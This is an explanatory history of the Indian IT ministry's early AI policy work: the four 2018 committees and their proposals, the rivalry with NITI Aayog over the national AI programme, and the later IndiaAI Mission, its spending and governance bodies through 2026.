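# MeitY's early AI policy work: the 2018 committees, the IndiaAI portal and RAISE 2020

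## Why did MeitY set up four AI committees in 2018?

The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) is India's central government ministry for electronics, the IT industry and online public services. It did its first work on artificial intelligence (AI) policy between 2018 and 2020. In early 2018 it set up four expert committees, whose reports are dated 2019. On 30 May 2020 it launched a national AI website with NASSCOM, the main association of India's software and IT services companies. Later that year it held a summit, RAISE 2020, with NITI Aayog, the government's policy think tank. NITI Aayog had published a national AI strategy in June 2018, and by 2020 the two had clashed over who should carry out the national AI programme.

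MeitY's official reason for the committees, given on Digital India's web page *Artificial Intelligence Committees Reports*, is AI's possible impact on the economy and society and the need for a policy framework. Almost any ministry could have given that reason in 2018, and others were acting on it. The commerce ministry's AI task force was just finishing its work, the defence ministry had a task force too, and the finance minister had just promised a national AI programme from NITI Aayog. MeitY announced its committees within days of that promise.

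### What each body can and cannot do

MeitY is a line ministry, with a minister, a budget and programmes to run. Its flagship in 2018 was Digital India, which aimed to put public services online. The February 2018 budget doubled the outlay for Digital India to over Rs 3,073 crore (about 31 billion rupees), according to Business Standard's *IT Min forms 4 groups to deliberate on Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a report from the Press Trust of India news agency.

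MeitY cannot commit very large sums on its own. The Expenditure Finance Committee, a finance ministry body, appraises large proposals before they go to the Cabinet, and the annual budget also limits the ministry's spending. ThePrint reports that MeitY proposed Rs 28,169 crore for 2026–27 and received Rs 21,632 crore. MeitY also does not run hospitals, schools or farm services, where much of the promised benefit of AI lies. One of its committees pointed out in the *Report of Committee* (2019) that healthcare and agriculture are state subjects under the constitution, so little can happen in either field without the state governments.

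NITI Aayog, by contrast, advises on strategy, brings ministries together and publishes papers, but seldom runs programmes itself. It can recommend that the health ministry adopt an AI system but can't make it do so. To run a large programme of its own, it needs the same financial clearances as any other government body.

NASSCOM has no public authority. It represents companies, many of which sell to the government, and it can offer MeitY experts, contacts and organising capacity. It was still involved in AI policy in April 2026, when MeitY (2026) listed it as a member of an expert committee on the subject.

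### August 2017 to February 2018

The commerce ministry acted before MeitY, setting up a Task Force on Artificial Intelligence for India's Economic Transformation on 24 August 2017 under V. Kamakoti of IIT Madras, one of the state-funded Indian Institutes of Technology. The Centre for Internet and Society's *AI Task Force Report* counted 18 members, two of them women, and noted a lack of members from civil society.

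In a July 2018 statement, reproduced in SCC Online's *Finalisation of National Artificial Intelligence Mission*, the commerce ministry said the task force had submitted its report on 19 January 2018. Kamakoti wrote in slides about the task force that draft findings went to the Prime Minister's Office and "key Ministries" at the end of January and that approval came in March. The published file is dated 20 March 2018, so the findings circulated inside the government for about two months before the public could read them. If MeitY was one of the key ministries, which seems likely given the subject, it had the findings when it announced its own committees.

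According to the Carnegie Endowment (2018), the task force chose ten fields for the rapid adoption of AI: farming, manufacturing, retail, financial technology, education, health care, public utilities, the environment, national security and aids for people with disabilities. It also recommended an inter-ministerial National Artificial Intelligence Mission, a new agency to coordinate the government's AI work. If the government had created that agency at once, the question of who was in charge of this work might not have arisen.

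MeitY had begun its own work on AI policy before the budget speech, so its interest was not simply a reaction to NITI Aayog's new role. On 18 January 2018, one day before the task force's official submission date, the IT minister, Ravi Shankar Prasad, chaired a workshop on AI with officials, academics and companies. John Philip of the National Informatics Centre, the government's in-house IT service, said the workshop was meant to gather ideas for an "ecosystem and policy framework". MeitY later used much the same words to explain the committees.

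In his February speech, Finance Minister Arun Jaitley gave the national AI programme to NITI Aayog, but accounts of the mandate differ. Business Standard reported that NITI Aayog would "initiate" a programme to direct India's efforts in AI, including research and the development of applications. *IT Ministry constitutes committees on artificial intelligence*, an article by Vandana in The Week, quoted Jaitley as promising a programme "to conduct research and development". NITI Aayog's own *National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* described the mandate as establishing the programme "with a view to guiding" research. A think tank can guide research through papers and meetings, but conducting it requires laboratories, staff and a budget, which ministries usually supply.

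On 8 February the Committee of Secretaries, which brings together the most senior civil servants from across the ministries, asked NITI Aayog for a national AI strategy, written in consultation with the relevant ministries, academia and the private sector. On 9 February a senior official told the Press Trust of India that MeitY had formed four committees on AI. The official didn't say when, so MeitY may have formed them before the secretaries met. Barely three weeks passed between Prasad's workshop and the announcement. In that time the government received one set of AI recommendations, promised a national programme, ordered a strategy and set up the four committees.

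### How far the tasks overlapped

The four committees worked to common terms of reference, as Committee C, the one on skills and research, confirms in its report. Binoj Koshy, in *India’s Comprehensive Plan for Artificial Intelligence (AI) Development and Governance*, gives a list of six. Koshy was writing in early 2025 and runs the 2018 committees together with a later subcommittee on AI governance, so the attribution needs some care. But the six items fit the subjects of the 2018 committees closely:

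- identify key areas for applying AI and suggest how to speed up adoption there;
- identify government systems where AI could lower costs and improve service;
- suggest a technical framework or platform for AI, including the availability of data;
- recommend policy on the legal framework, data privacy and cyber security;
- suggest how to deal with concerns about employment, skilling and re-skilling;
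- recommend a framework for AI research and for centres of excellence.

Most of this was already in the brief of Kamakoti's task force. According to Kamakoti's slides, the task force was to find specific application areas, promote research, education and capability, reduce negative effects, and propose policy and regulatory measures. Swarajya's *Too Little, Too Late*, an article critical of the task force's pace, adds that its terms included using AI to save costs in governance, which is nearly the same as the second item on MeitY's list. MeitY's version added the shared technical platform and the explicit mention of data and cyber security. An IT ministry has expertise in these matters, so they make the best case for a separate exercise, though they would have justified one or two committees more easily than four.

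The overlap with NITI Aayog was different because the secretaries wanted a strategy from it, whereas MeitY wanted a policy framework from its committees. In principle, the framework could have informed the strategy, since NITI Aayog had orders to consult the ministries. But NITI Aayog published its strategy on 4 June 2018, less than four months after the committees were announced, and Committee C's report is dated more than a year later.

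The Centre for Internet and Society's *The AI Task Force Report*, a review of the task force's work, called for either a single AI body or a clear division of roles between ministries. The government did neither at the time. A commerce ministry summary in July 2018 listed the task force, NITI Aayog's paper and MeitY's four committees without explaining how they fitted together. Confusion over the roles of NITI Aayog and MeitY later led the government to appoint another committee, under its principal scientific adviser, to sort them out, according to Inc42's *Govt Appoints New Committee To Resolve NITI, MeitY's Conflict Over AI Mission*. In April 2026, MeitY issued an order, *Constitution of AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG)* (2026), creating a group to coordinate AI policy across ministries, departments and regulators.

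### The four committees and their members

MeitY gave the committees letters and the following subjects:

- **Committee A**: platforms and data for AI
- **Committee B**: the use of AI in national missions in key sectors, a national mission being a government programme that directs several ministries and institutions at one stated goal
- **Committee C**: technological capabilities, policy enablers, skilling and re-skilling, and research and development
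- **Committee D**: cyber security, safety, and legal and ethical issues

Committee B's remit seems to have grown during 2018. In February, both Business Standard and Vandana described one of the four committees as dealing with "citizen-centric" uses of AI, and neither mentioned national missions. By July, the commerce ministry listed a committee on "identifying National Missions in key sectors". If the two are the same committee, as the other three subjects suggest, it had moved from improving public services towards choosing the country's AI priorities, which was also NITI Aayog's task.

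The official who announced the committees said they included directors of the Indian Institutes of Technology, officials from the industry association NASSCOM, private sector representatives and eminent researchers. The chair of Committee C, R. Chandrashekhar, had been the top civil servant at both MeitY and the telecom department, and was president of NASSCOM until March 2018. If he chaired the committee from the start, he was still head of NASSCOM for the first weeks of a government inquiry whose topics included how the government should support and regulate the industry. The next president of NASSCOM, Debjani Ghosh, and a vice president, K. S. Viswanathan, took part as invited members.

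Vishal Dhupar of Nvidia, the American company whose chips most AI developers use, was a full member. S. Anantha, a director at Intel, another American chip company, attended as an invitee. The academic members were the directors of IIT Hyderabad and IIIT Delhi, and Kamakoti, who had finished serving on another AI panel only months earlier. The rest were the director of the Mumbai centre of C-DAC, a state-run computing research organisation, and B. K. Murthy, a MeitY official, who was the convenor. MeitY lists ten people, none from a civil society group, trade union or consumer body. The lack of a workers' representative is a real gap, because the committee's subject included job losses and retraining.

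A committee on skills needs to know what employers want, and NASSCOM already had a training platform that the committee could study. Academics and officials also filled half the seats, so it would be too simple to conclude that industry wrote the report for its own benefit. Still, the committee's proposals gave NASSCOM substantial work, including overseeing re-skilling jointly with MeitY and serving as coordinating partner for a national AI portal. The committee also wanted light regulation of AI, except for controls on how data is used. It had no member from a privacy or labour group, who might have contested some of these proposals.

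### A report from July 2019 that reads like early 2018

The cover of Committee C's report is dated July 2019, seventeen months after the committees were announced, but the text is older. The report says that NITI Aayog and MeitY "are actively working to create a National AI Strategy document", although NITI Aayog had put its strategy online thirteen months before the cover date. It also describes the Kamakoti report as recently released, which fits the spring of 2018. The latest date in the report is April 2018, when Ghosh took over at NASSCOM, and the table of foreign AI strategies at the back stops at October 2017.

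Most of the report was therefore probably written before June 2018. It is unclear from the text whether the committee finished on time and MeitY held the report back, or the committee left a draft and never updated it. The answer matters more for judging the ministry than for reading the report. Committee C had warned that the window was small and that failing to act quickly would mean a lost opportunity. It described its paper as "the starting point" for a national AI strategy, which was a reasonable ambition in April 2018. By July 2019, NITI Aayog's strategy was in circulation and the committee's advice had to compete with it.

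The committees do not seem to have read each other's final work. Committee C wrote that it "presumed" Committee A would cover access to data and individual rights, and that Committee D would cover ethics, security and law. Committee C still included several pages on privacy, accountability and discrimination, and left MeitY to deal with "overlaps and possible inconsistencies across committees".

It is unclear when the four reports became public. MeitY's notice that they are in the public domain, which SCC Online also carried, is undated, and a report's cover date may not be its release date.

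## What did the four committees recommend, and what became of it?

Committee C set out its proposals and reasoning at length. For Committees A, B and D, this section relies on short summaries from Chronicle India, a publisher of study material for civil service exams, beginning with *Committee on Platforms and Data for AI*. The summaries show what these committees proposed, but not how they argued for it or what they left out.

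### Committee A and the shared data platform

Committee A wanted an open National Artificial Intelligence Resource Platform (NAIRP), a central hub for knowledge about AI and machine learning that would combine data, software tools and research literature from many owners. To make that possible, the committee proposed a common standard for metadata, the information that describes a resource. For a dataset, this might include what it contains, who owns it, when it was collected and what others may do with it. Without a common standard, a search for crop records could miss some of them because their owners described them differently.

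The committee also asked for an analysis of gaps and for data sharing that was "unbiased, reliable, safe, open, inclusive". These are aims more than rules, and someone has to decide which comes first when openness and safety conflict, as they can over hospital records.

Committee C similarly suggested a government-owned Data Institute or Exchange, housed in a university, that would obtain data from government departments, clean and label it, and supply it to researchers. It also told the government to "fix" data.gov.in, India's existing open data website. Much official data was still on paper or in inconsistent formats, so a new website alone would not have solved the problem.

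IIT Kharagpur took up the NAIRP name. DT Next's *IIT-KGP, Amazon join hands to develop AI portal* (2019) reported at the end of August that the institute would build a National Artificial Intelligence Resource Portal with Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing business. The name differs from Committee A's only in its last word, and the plan also included a metadata standard of the institute's own, so this was very probably the same project. But *India’s Own AI Resource Platform*, in the institute's magazine, KGP Chronicle, credited the idea to Partha Pratim Chakrabarti, a professor there, and the first funding to the education ministry. It mentioned neither MeitY nor Committee A.

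The Kharagpur version was largely for learners. According to IIT Kharagpur's *National Artificial Intelligence Resource Portal (NAIRP)*, users would search for papers, datasets and software, take free video courses, and do programming exercises that the system would mark automatically. The exercises would at first run on Amazon's cloud, for which the company contributed promotional credits. The undated project page still describes the platform as under development.

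AIKosh, a public platform for datasets and AI models, is the closest thing India now has to Committee A's hub. It opened in March 2025 under the IndiaAI Mission, the national AI programme that MeitY runs. The idea had come up again in a 2023 report by an IndiaAI expert group, which had a working group devoted to an "India Dataset Platform".

By February 2026 AIKosh had 7,541 datasets and 273 models from 20 sectors, according to PIB, the government's press office. Use was more modest, with about 385,000 visits, 11,000 registered users and 26,000 downloads up to December 2025, or between two and three downloads per registered user. *Accessing AI Data*, an assessment by the Indian think tank IMPRI, treats the platform's growth as proof of an active national resource. But the growth was fastest in the number of datasets and models, which measures how much institutions upload rather than how much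 of it is used.

AIKosh does much of what Committee A wanted. That doesn't show the committee influenced it, because a shared data repository is an obvious idea and two of the four committees proposed one.

### Committee B's missions and contests

Committee B proposed first choosing national missions in each sector. Chronicle India's *Committee on Leveraging AI for identifying National Missions in Key Sectors* gives an open-ended list of sectors: agriculture and food, water, the environment, education, transport, law, finance and governance. For each mission, the government would identify important technical tasks and hold contests to solve them. In a hypothetical water mission, teams might predict groundwater levels from well readings. Ministries would put their data on common platforms in well-defined formats for contestants to use. The last step would be a series of AI grand challenges,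 large public problems meant to "catch the imagination of the nation".

Eight or more sectors, each with its own missions, would have spread money and attention thinly unless someone ranked them.

Committee C left the choice of missions to Committee B but described how to run projects under those missions. In each sector, NITI Aayog and MeitY would help the responsible ministry pick a few problems. Three to five states would compete to host pilots, and companies would volunteer to build them. Each pilot would have to produce results within six to twelve months, suit local infrastructure and literacy levels, and be cheap enough for mass use. Start-ups would get public support, while large companies would fund their own work.

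Under this arrangement, the government would need to invite bids only when it wanted to expand a successful pilot. The committee reasoned that officials cannot write a tender for a solution nobody has specified yet. That is a fair point, but a company that has spent a year on the pilot will have helped define the problem and will have a large advantage over its rivals in the later tender, and the committee proposed no safeguard against this.

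### Committee D on security and anonymity

Committee D called for AI tools to defend computer systems against attack, and for research into the new weaknesses that AI applications introduce. According to Chronicle India's *Committee on Cyber Security, Safety, Legal and Ethical Issues*, the committee also wanted the government to hold security competitions and then support the best teams.

Its other main proposal was infrastructure for anonymisation, the removal or alteration of details that identify people in a dataset. This is harder than deleting names, because a birth date, postcode and sex together are often enough to identify someone. A shared service could spare each department from solving the problem alone. Committee A's plans for open data would have depended on something like this.

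Committee D's title also covered safety, law and ethics, but Chronicle India describes its task more narrowly, as a study of the link between AI and cyber security. That summary has too little detail to show what the committee concluded about ethics or about who should pay when an AI system causes harm.

### Committee C's council, secretariat and centres

Committee C thought India's AI effort needed a permanent structure and proposed one with three parts. A National Council on AI, with members from government, universities and industry, would sit at the top and be responsible for the national strategy. Similar councils in each sector would steer the missions. Because AI affected the work of so many ministries, the committee suggested that NITI Aayog set up the national council and pass its advice on to them.

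The council would meet only occasionally, so the committee proposed a permanent secretariat to support it. This office would draft and update the strategy, act as a think tank, and coordinate the work of ministries, missions and research centres. The committee wanted it housed in MeitY because the work was technical. Although NITI Aayog would have held the senior position, MeitY would have had the staff and probably most of the influence over daily decisions.

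The third part was a group of Centres of Excellence, which would do research, train specialists and support pilots. Central and state governments would pay at least part of the cost. Universities would lead the more scientific centres, and companies would lead the more practical ones. The committee wanted the centres to be loosely coordinated because it believed researchers in a new field need the freedom to experiment "and even fail".

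The committee named nine universities as possible hosts, with about 250 AI researchers on their faculties in total, along with two research centres outside the universities. Three of the committee's members worked at universities on the list and so were recommending money for their own employers, though this would have been hard to avoid in such a small field.

### What the committee wanted to spend

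The largest sum was Rs 5,000 crore (50 billion rupees) over five years for reskilling. The committee assumed that training and assessment would cost Rs 25,000 a person, so the money would cover two million people. That would use the whole fund, although the committee wanted the same fund to pay for "the different activities" of the programme. The scheme would have cost Rs 1,000 crore a year, about a third of Digital India's total allocation in the 2018 budget.

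Much of the training would have gone through FutureSkills, an online marketplace that the IT industry sponsored. Users could look up a job, see which skills it required, choose a course and earn a certificate. The industry had identified twelve AI jobs for the platform, including data scientist, software engineer and solution architect. All twelve suit people who already work in IT or have a technical education. The committee expected automation to reduce the need for truck and taxi drivers, but it offered them little beyond a general call for retraining.

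For start-ups, it proposed that MeitY create a Rs 2,000 crore fund of funds, which would put money into private investment funds whose managers would choose the companies. The managers would need at least five years' experience of investing in Indian technology start-ups, and they would give extra weight to founders working on problems specific to India. Officials would not have had to choose companies themselves, but they would also have had little say over which problems the money went to.

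Two smaller schemes aimed to attract people and companies from abroad. The government would pay half the cost of bringing ten AI experts of Indian origin to India in the first year, up to $100,000 each. It would also offer foreign start-ups grants of $250,000 to run pilots in India for a year, provided they opened an Indian office.

### Light regulation, with an exception for data

Committee C wanted the government to encourage the use of AI, remove old rules that hindered it, and leave new controls for later. It argued that large-scale use in India was still "in its infancy" and that premature regulation could stifle the industry. It made an exception for rules on the use of data, which the government was already preparing, but said even these should not be so strict that they held back AI development.

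The committee identified many obstacles, including onerous permissions for testing drones, unclear rules on digital maps, and laws that security researchers could break by probing a website even with its owner's consent. It also suggested sandboxes, controlled settings where companies can test a product without immediately facing all the usual regulations.

For new rules it adapted a model by Urs Gasser and Virgilio Almeida, who divide the governance of AI into layers:

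- **Short term:** data quality, technical standards, transparency and accountability of algorithms, and policies that make trials easier
- **Medium term:** ethical principles, developed through international discussion and study of AI's effects
- **Long term:** social and legal questions, including institutions to regulate AI

The committee set no dates for these stages, though the risks it described were reasons to act quickly. It wrote that some algorithms have hundreds of millions of adjustable parameters and that it may be impossible to work out how they reached a result, which makes AI "less accountable to the user". It also warned that a system trained on biased or unrepresentative data could discriminate against people without anyone intending it.

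The example applications that MeitY published in the same report include predictive policing, surveillance, and the automation of personnel and legal work. A biased result in these uses can deprive someone of a job or make them a police suspect. Under the committee's timetable, a police force could have deployed such a system years before the government agreed on ethical principles, let alone passed a law.

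The committee partly addressed this. It put accountability on its short-term list and wanted governments to decide which uses of AI must be explainable. It also pointed to a standard for reducing bias in algorithms that the IEEE, an international engineers' association, was preparing. But a voluntary standard gives no remedy to someone a system has wrongly rejected. There was a real case for delaying a general AI law, since one written in 2018 might well have fitted later systems badly, but the case for delaying narrow rules on policing or hiring is much weaker.

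Some of the committee's advice also suited the companies represented on it. It called on governments to "eliminate unwarranted data localization mandates", meaning rules that require firms to store data inside the country. It would allow restrictions on data flows only for national security concerns that could not be met in any other way. Global chip makers and Indian IT firms with foreign clients gain when data can cross borders freely, but the advice was not merely self-serving, because medical researchers who want to pool records from several countries gain too. The committee also asked for safe harbours for healthcare intermediaries, which would protect them from legal liability under certain conditions.

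Many of these recommendations are addressed to "governments" in general rather than to India's. Part of the chapter may come from a text written for a wider audience, which would explain why the chapter has little on Indian courts, police or regulators.

### A coordinating body, eight years later

MeitY's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025), written by a panel under Balaraman Ravindran of IIT Madras, returned to the idea of a central body for AI policy. Sejal Sharma reported in Hindustan Times that the panel wanted a permanent AI Governance Group under the government's Principal Scientific Adviser. MeitY would be the lead ministry, while other ministries and regulators would govern AI in their own fields. An official explainer from PIB also lists an AI Safety Institute and an expert committee on technology and policy.

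MeitY set up this group by order in April 2026 under a longer name, the AI Governance and Economic Group. IAPP's *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*, a bulletin from an association of privacy professionals, called it India's first formal top-level body of its kind. The leadership had changed since the Guidelines. Vikaspedia's *India establishes AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG) for unified national strategy* lists the IT minister as chair, MeitY's top civil servant as convener, and the Principal Scientific Adviser and the chief executive of NITI Aayog as ordinary members.

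Committee C had proposed a council with a similar purpose but a different balance of power. It would have come from NITI Aayog and included companies and academics alongside officials. The 2026 group has ten members, all from government, and MeitY chairs and convenes it. MeitY gave places on the expert committee, one level down, to NASSCOM, two other industry bodies and two professors.

Vikaspedia traces the group to the Guidelines and the government's annual Economic Survey, and does not mention the 2018 committees. The group's tasks go beyond those of Committee C's council in some respects. It must sort uses of AI into "deploy", "pilot" and "defer", according to whether the data, skills and laws are ready and whether workers can adjust. It must also assess the effects on jobs in advance and draw up transition plans. Committee C had estimated the cost of retraining eight years earlier, but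 had not proposed holding back any use of AI until workers were ready.

### From guidelines towards a law

The Guidelines are also close to Committee C's position on regulation. They are not binding, and one of their seven principles is "Innovation over Restraint". *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) says they rely on oversight by sector regulators. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), India still had no AI regulator and no AI-specific powers in October 2026.

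MeitY departed from this position in March 2024, when it issued an advisory that required online platforms to get government permission before releasing an under-tested AI model. It withdrew that requirement on 15 March and asked for warnings on the output of such models instead.

India has made binding rules mainly for data and online content. Parliament passed a data protection law in 2023, and its detailed rules, issued in November 2025, take effect in stages until 2027. In 2026 the government amended its rules for online platforms to cover the labelling and removal of AI-generated material. This sequence roughly matches the order Committee C recommended, with data law first, ethical principles next and a general AI law last. But work on data protection was under way before the committee reported, so the committee cannot take credit for the data law.

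Pressure for a general law grew in 2026. On 30 March, Parliament's Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology, under Nishikant Dubey, presented a report on the impact of AI (Lok Sabha Secretariat, 2026). According to PRS Legislative Research's *Standing Committee Report Summary*, the committee studied existing regulation and the use of AI in finance, energy, security, defence and agriculture. It called on the government to explore a comprehensive law on AI, which is weaker than demanding a bill but goes further than the Guidelines.

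The government at first held that India did not yet need a law covering all sectors. On 8 October the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, promised a consultation paper on regulation within a month, with safety as its main concern. IANS's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026) reported his view that legislation alone could not govern AI and that industry was primarily responsible for dealing with its risks. Two weeks later, according to EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026), Vaishnaw said the risks now warranted a law.

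The consultation paper was still delayed on 6 December, four weeks after the minister's deadline. MeitY cited developments in advanced AI models (Hindustan Times, *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed*, 2026).

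## How did MeitY's plans relate to NITI Aayog's #AIforAll strategy?

NITI Aayog and MeitY's committees drew up their plans at the same time. MeitY expected the committees' findings by the end of April 2018, according to Analytics India Magazine, about five weeks before NITI Aayog published its strategy. Many of the proposals were similar. In 2019 NITI Aayog and MeitY both asked the finance ministry for money, and a dispute followed over who should run the national AI programme.

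### What NITI Aayog meant by #AIforAll

NITI Aayog defined #AIforAll as "technology leadership in AI for achieving the greater good". It wanted the government to judge uses of AI by their social benefit more than by the revenue they bring in. Companies tend to put too little money into a system when most of the benefit goes to people who don't pay for it, and NITI Aayog thought the government should lead in such fields. It chose five:

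- **Healthcare:** better access to affordable care
- **Agriculture:** higher farm incomes and productivity, and less waste
- **Education:** better access and quality
- **Smart cities and infrastructure:** services for a growing urban population
- **Smart mobility and transport:** safer travel and less congestion

NITI Aayog accepted that India was some way from producing pioneering AI. It therefore wanted India to start by adapting existing technology to local problems while building up research, and later to offer the results to other developing countries.

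The strategy proposed two kinds of research institution. Centres of Research Excellence (COREs) would do basic research, and International Centres of Transformational AI (ICTAIs) would develop and deploy applications with private companies. It also proposed a shared cloud computing platform, AIRAWAT, so that each centre would not have to buy its own machines, and a National AI Marketplace for data, data labelling and finished models. NITI Aayog hoped that labelling work would employ some of the people who lost their jobs to automation.

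NITI Aayog organised its discussion of ethics around fairness, accountability and transparency, and suggested an ethics council at each CORE. It also called for a data protection framework, separate rules for each sector and the use of international standards. The councils could have supervised researchers at the centres, but not a hospital or police force that bought an AI system from a company.

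NITI Aayog left costs and execution out of its strategy, on the grounds that these needed wider consultation. This was reasonable for a discussion paper, but it meant the government had a national strategy without a budget or a body to carry it out.

### Surveillance and other criticisms

In *NITI Aayog Discussion Paper*, Abraham, Hickok and colleagues responded to the strategy on behalf of the Centre for Internet and Society. They welcomed it and found that it covered ethics more fully than Kamakoti's task force had. Their most serious objection was to the chapter on smart cities, where NITI Aayog suggested using a sophisticated surveillance system and social media monitoring tools to check people's movements online and offline for public safety.

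Police normally need reasonable grounds for suspicion before they investigate someone, but a system of this kind watches everyone. Abraham and colleagues argued that it conflicted with constitutional standards of due process and threatened privacy, free expression and freedom of assembly. NITI Aayog had recognised the effect on privacy but had not insisted that such surveillance be lawful and meet international human rights standards.

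They also objected to the description of India as an "ideal test-bed" for AI. India had no comprehensive privacy law in 2018, so people harmed in a trial would have had little protection. They rejected the idea that a biased system corrects itself as it trains on more data, because data quality matters too. They suggested certification, discrimination impact assessments and investigations by a privacy regulator. They also wanted a human involved wherever an AI system posed significant risks to safety or rights, and an off switch for every system that acts physically on the world.

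Some of this is a lot to expect of a first discussion paper. The criticism about surveillance is harder to dismiss on those grounds, because NITI Aayog had made a specific proposal and left out the safeguards.

Abraham and colleagues also criticised the choice of sectors, which left out manufacturing, services, defence and aids for people with disabilities. The task force had covered three of these in some form. They complained that NITI Aayog had released the paper quietly and without inviting public comments. They also thought a government think tank should have set out what each department could do about AI, which might have helped a year later. NITI Aayog returned to ethics in its 2021 papers on responsible AI.

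### Where the two sets of plans overlapped

| Subject | NITI Aayog's strategy | MeitY's committees |
|---|---|---|
| Sectors | Healthcare, agriculture, education, cities, transport | An open-ended list that includes agriculture, education, transport, water, law and finance |
| Research | COREs for basic research; ICTAIs for applications, with companies | Centres of Excellence, with universities leading the scientific ones and companies the practical ones |
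| Data | A marketplace for data, labelling and models | An open hub (NAIRP) and a government data exchange |
| Jobs | Reskilling, and new work such as data labelling | Reskilling for two million people, largely through an IT industry platform |
| Rules | Data protection and sector-by-sector regulation | Data rules first, a general AI law much later |
| Cost | Left out | Rs 5,000 crore for reskilling and Rs 2,000 crore for start-ups |

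The plans duplicated each other most clearly in their research centres. Both separated basic from applied research and gave companies a large part in the applied work. The plans may be alike partly because the two bodies took advice from some of the same organisations. NITI Aayog thanked NASSCOM, Nvidia and Intel for their contributions, and all three were also represented in Committee C's discussions.

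The plans for data had the same purpose but different methods. Committee A wanted owners to share their data openly, while NITI Aayog wanted a market in which buyers and sellers would set the price. A hospital or a state government might have received both requests for the same records. But AIRAWAT would have complemented Committee A's hub, since researchers need processing power as well as data.

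The two bodies don't seem to have tried the division of labour that Committee C had proposed before they applied for money separately.

### The dispute of 2019

Most accounts of the dispute come from unnamed officials who spoke to the Economic Times, an Indian business newspaper. Trade publications then repeated their remarks, so several reports of the same claim may share a single source.

MeitY announced a national AI centre in January 2019 and, according to Analytics Insight, expected to set it up by July. It also sent the Expenditure Finance Committee a Rs 400 crore proposal for a national AI programme, covering a national AI portal, application development, and trials in health and education. The request was far smaller than the Rs 7,000 crore needed for just two of the measures Committee C had recommended to MeitY, a reskilling scheme and a start-up fund.

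NITI Aayog asked for much more. FII News' *Planned*, citing an Economic Times report of 19 May, put NITI Aayog's proposal at Rs 7,500 crore over three years for AIRAWAT, five research centres and 20 AI adoption centres. Singal's *NITI Aayog Proposes INR 7,500 Crore Investment for AI-Development* gave the same total. The Expenditure Finance Committee later cleared Rs 7,000 crore to 2024–25, about half the annual amount proposed. An official quoted by Analytics India Magazine said NITI Aayog would probably act as the line ministry, an unusual role for a think tank.

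Some trade reports misprint the Rs 7,000 crore and Rs 400 crore as Rs 7 crore and Rs 4 crore.

MeitY raised its objection at a meeting between ministries, which Entrackr dates to August 2019. Its officials said NITI Aayog's plan overlapped in many places with the ministry's own work. According to Electronics B2B, MeitY had already opposed NITI Aayog's role in AI several times. A NITI Aayog official replied that AI "cannot be a monopoly of one ministry", a quote Entrackr also carried. The official wanted a national movement in which every department adopted AI without duplicating the others' work.

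MeitY was right about the overlap, since both bodies planned work on health and education and both wanted new national centres. But the overlap was as much a reason to cut MeitY's plan as NITI Aayog's, and NITI Aayog could cite the finance minister's 2018 budget speech and the larger clearance. NITI Aayog's own argument, that every department can adopt AI, was weaker because it did not settle which department should hold Rs 7,000 crore and answer for how it is spent.

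### The VijayRaghavan panel and the transfer to MeitY

In October 2019 the government formed a four-member panel to settle the dispute between MeitY and NITI Aayog, as GKToday's *K Vijay Raghavan committee to resolve MeitY and NITI fight* (2019) reported on 23 October. K. VijayRaghavan, the Principal Scientific Adviser, chaired the panel. The other members were the chief executive of NITI Aayog and the top civil servants of MeitY and the Department of Science and Technology.

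In *Indian government intervenes in battle over AI roles*, Hunt (2019) described the panel's task as removing duplication and specifying what each agency would do. Half of the panel's members led the organisations in dispute. The third department also had an interest because it ran a research programme with an AI component. A senior NITI Aayog official nevertheless told the Economic Times that there was no tension with MeitY.

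The first official sign of the outcome came on 17 September 2020, in a written answer to the upper house of Parliament. In Rajya Sabha's *National strategy on artificial intelligence* (2020), the planning minister, Rao Inderjit Singh, stated that MeitY was steering the draft Cabinet note on implementing the strategy and that the note was under examination. MeitY had therefore taken over the main proposal. Singh added that the Department of Science and Technology would run the AI part of its own research programme along the lines of NITI Aayog's recommendations.

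Communications Today's *MeitY to implement AI mission, while Niti Aayog will help in planning*, an undated reprint from the Economic Times, went further. It quoted unnamed officials who said MeitY had permission to run the programme and NITI Aayog would help with planning and support. The article must date from the last three months of 2020, because it describes the 2019 panel as set up "last year" and refers to a minister's recent speech at the government's AI summit, which PIB's *RAISE- 2020 Summit* (2020) dates to 5–9 October.

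The same officials said MeitY was writing a new proposal with a budget "close" to NITI Aayog's. MeitY would thus take over a programme with a budget more than seventeen times its original request. A NITI Aayog official said the think tank seldom implemented programmes, although a year earlier it had been preparing to run this one.

### The IndiaAI Mission and its spending

The Cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission on 7 March 2024, nearly three and a half years after the minister's written answer. ThePrint's *MeitY failed to convince finance ministry for funds for key tech initiatives* (2026) gives the mission's budget as Rs 10,371 crore over five years, almost 50% more than NITI Aayog's plan, without adjusting for inflation.

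The Mission has seven parts: computing, datasets, applications, AI models, skills, finance for start-ups, and safe and trusted AI. veda.ng, a personal website citing a February 2026 parliamentary answer, gives the planned budget split. Start-ups would receive Rs 1,942.5 crore, very close to the fund Committee C proposed. Skills would receive Rs 883 crore, less than a fifth of what the committee wanted for reskilling, and safe and trusted AI would receive about 0.2 per cent of the total. Outside the Mission, the state-run C-DAC still uses the AIRAWAT name.

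Spending began slowly. The Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology's *Demands for Grants (2026-27)* (2026) gives these official figures, in crores of rupees:

| Financial year | Original budget | Revised budget | Spent |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2024–25 | 551.75 | 173.00 | 19.24 |
| 2025–26 | 2,000.00 | 800.00 | 256.86 by 31 December 2025 |
| 2026–27 | 1,000.00 | – | – |

By the end of 2025, more than a third of the way through the five years, MeitY had spent about Rs 276 crore, less than 3 per cent of the total. It would have had to spend another Rs 543 crore in three months to use even the revised budget for 2025–26. Menon (2026), in *Demand for Grants 2026-27 Analysis*, assumed it would do so and still found that the Mission had used less than half of its original budget in each year.

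The parliamentary answer that veda.ng cites gives a slightly later figure. IndiaAI, the MeitY unit in charge of the Mission, had received Rs 400.94 crore by 9 February 2026. This is money received rather than spent, so it does not show that spending rose by Rs 125 crore in six weeks.

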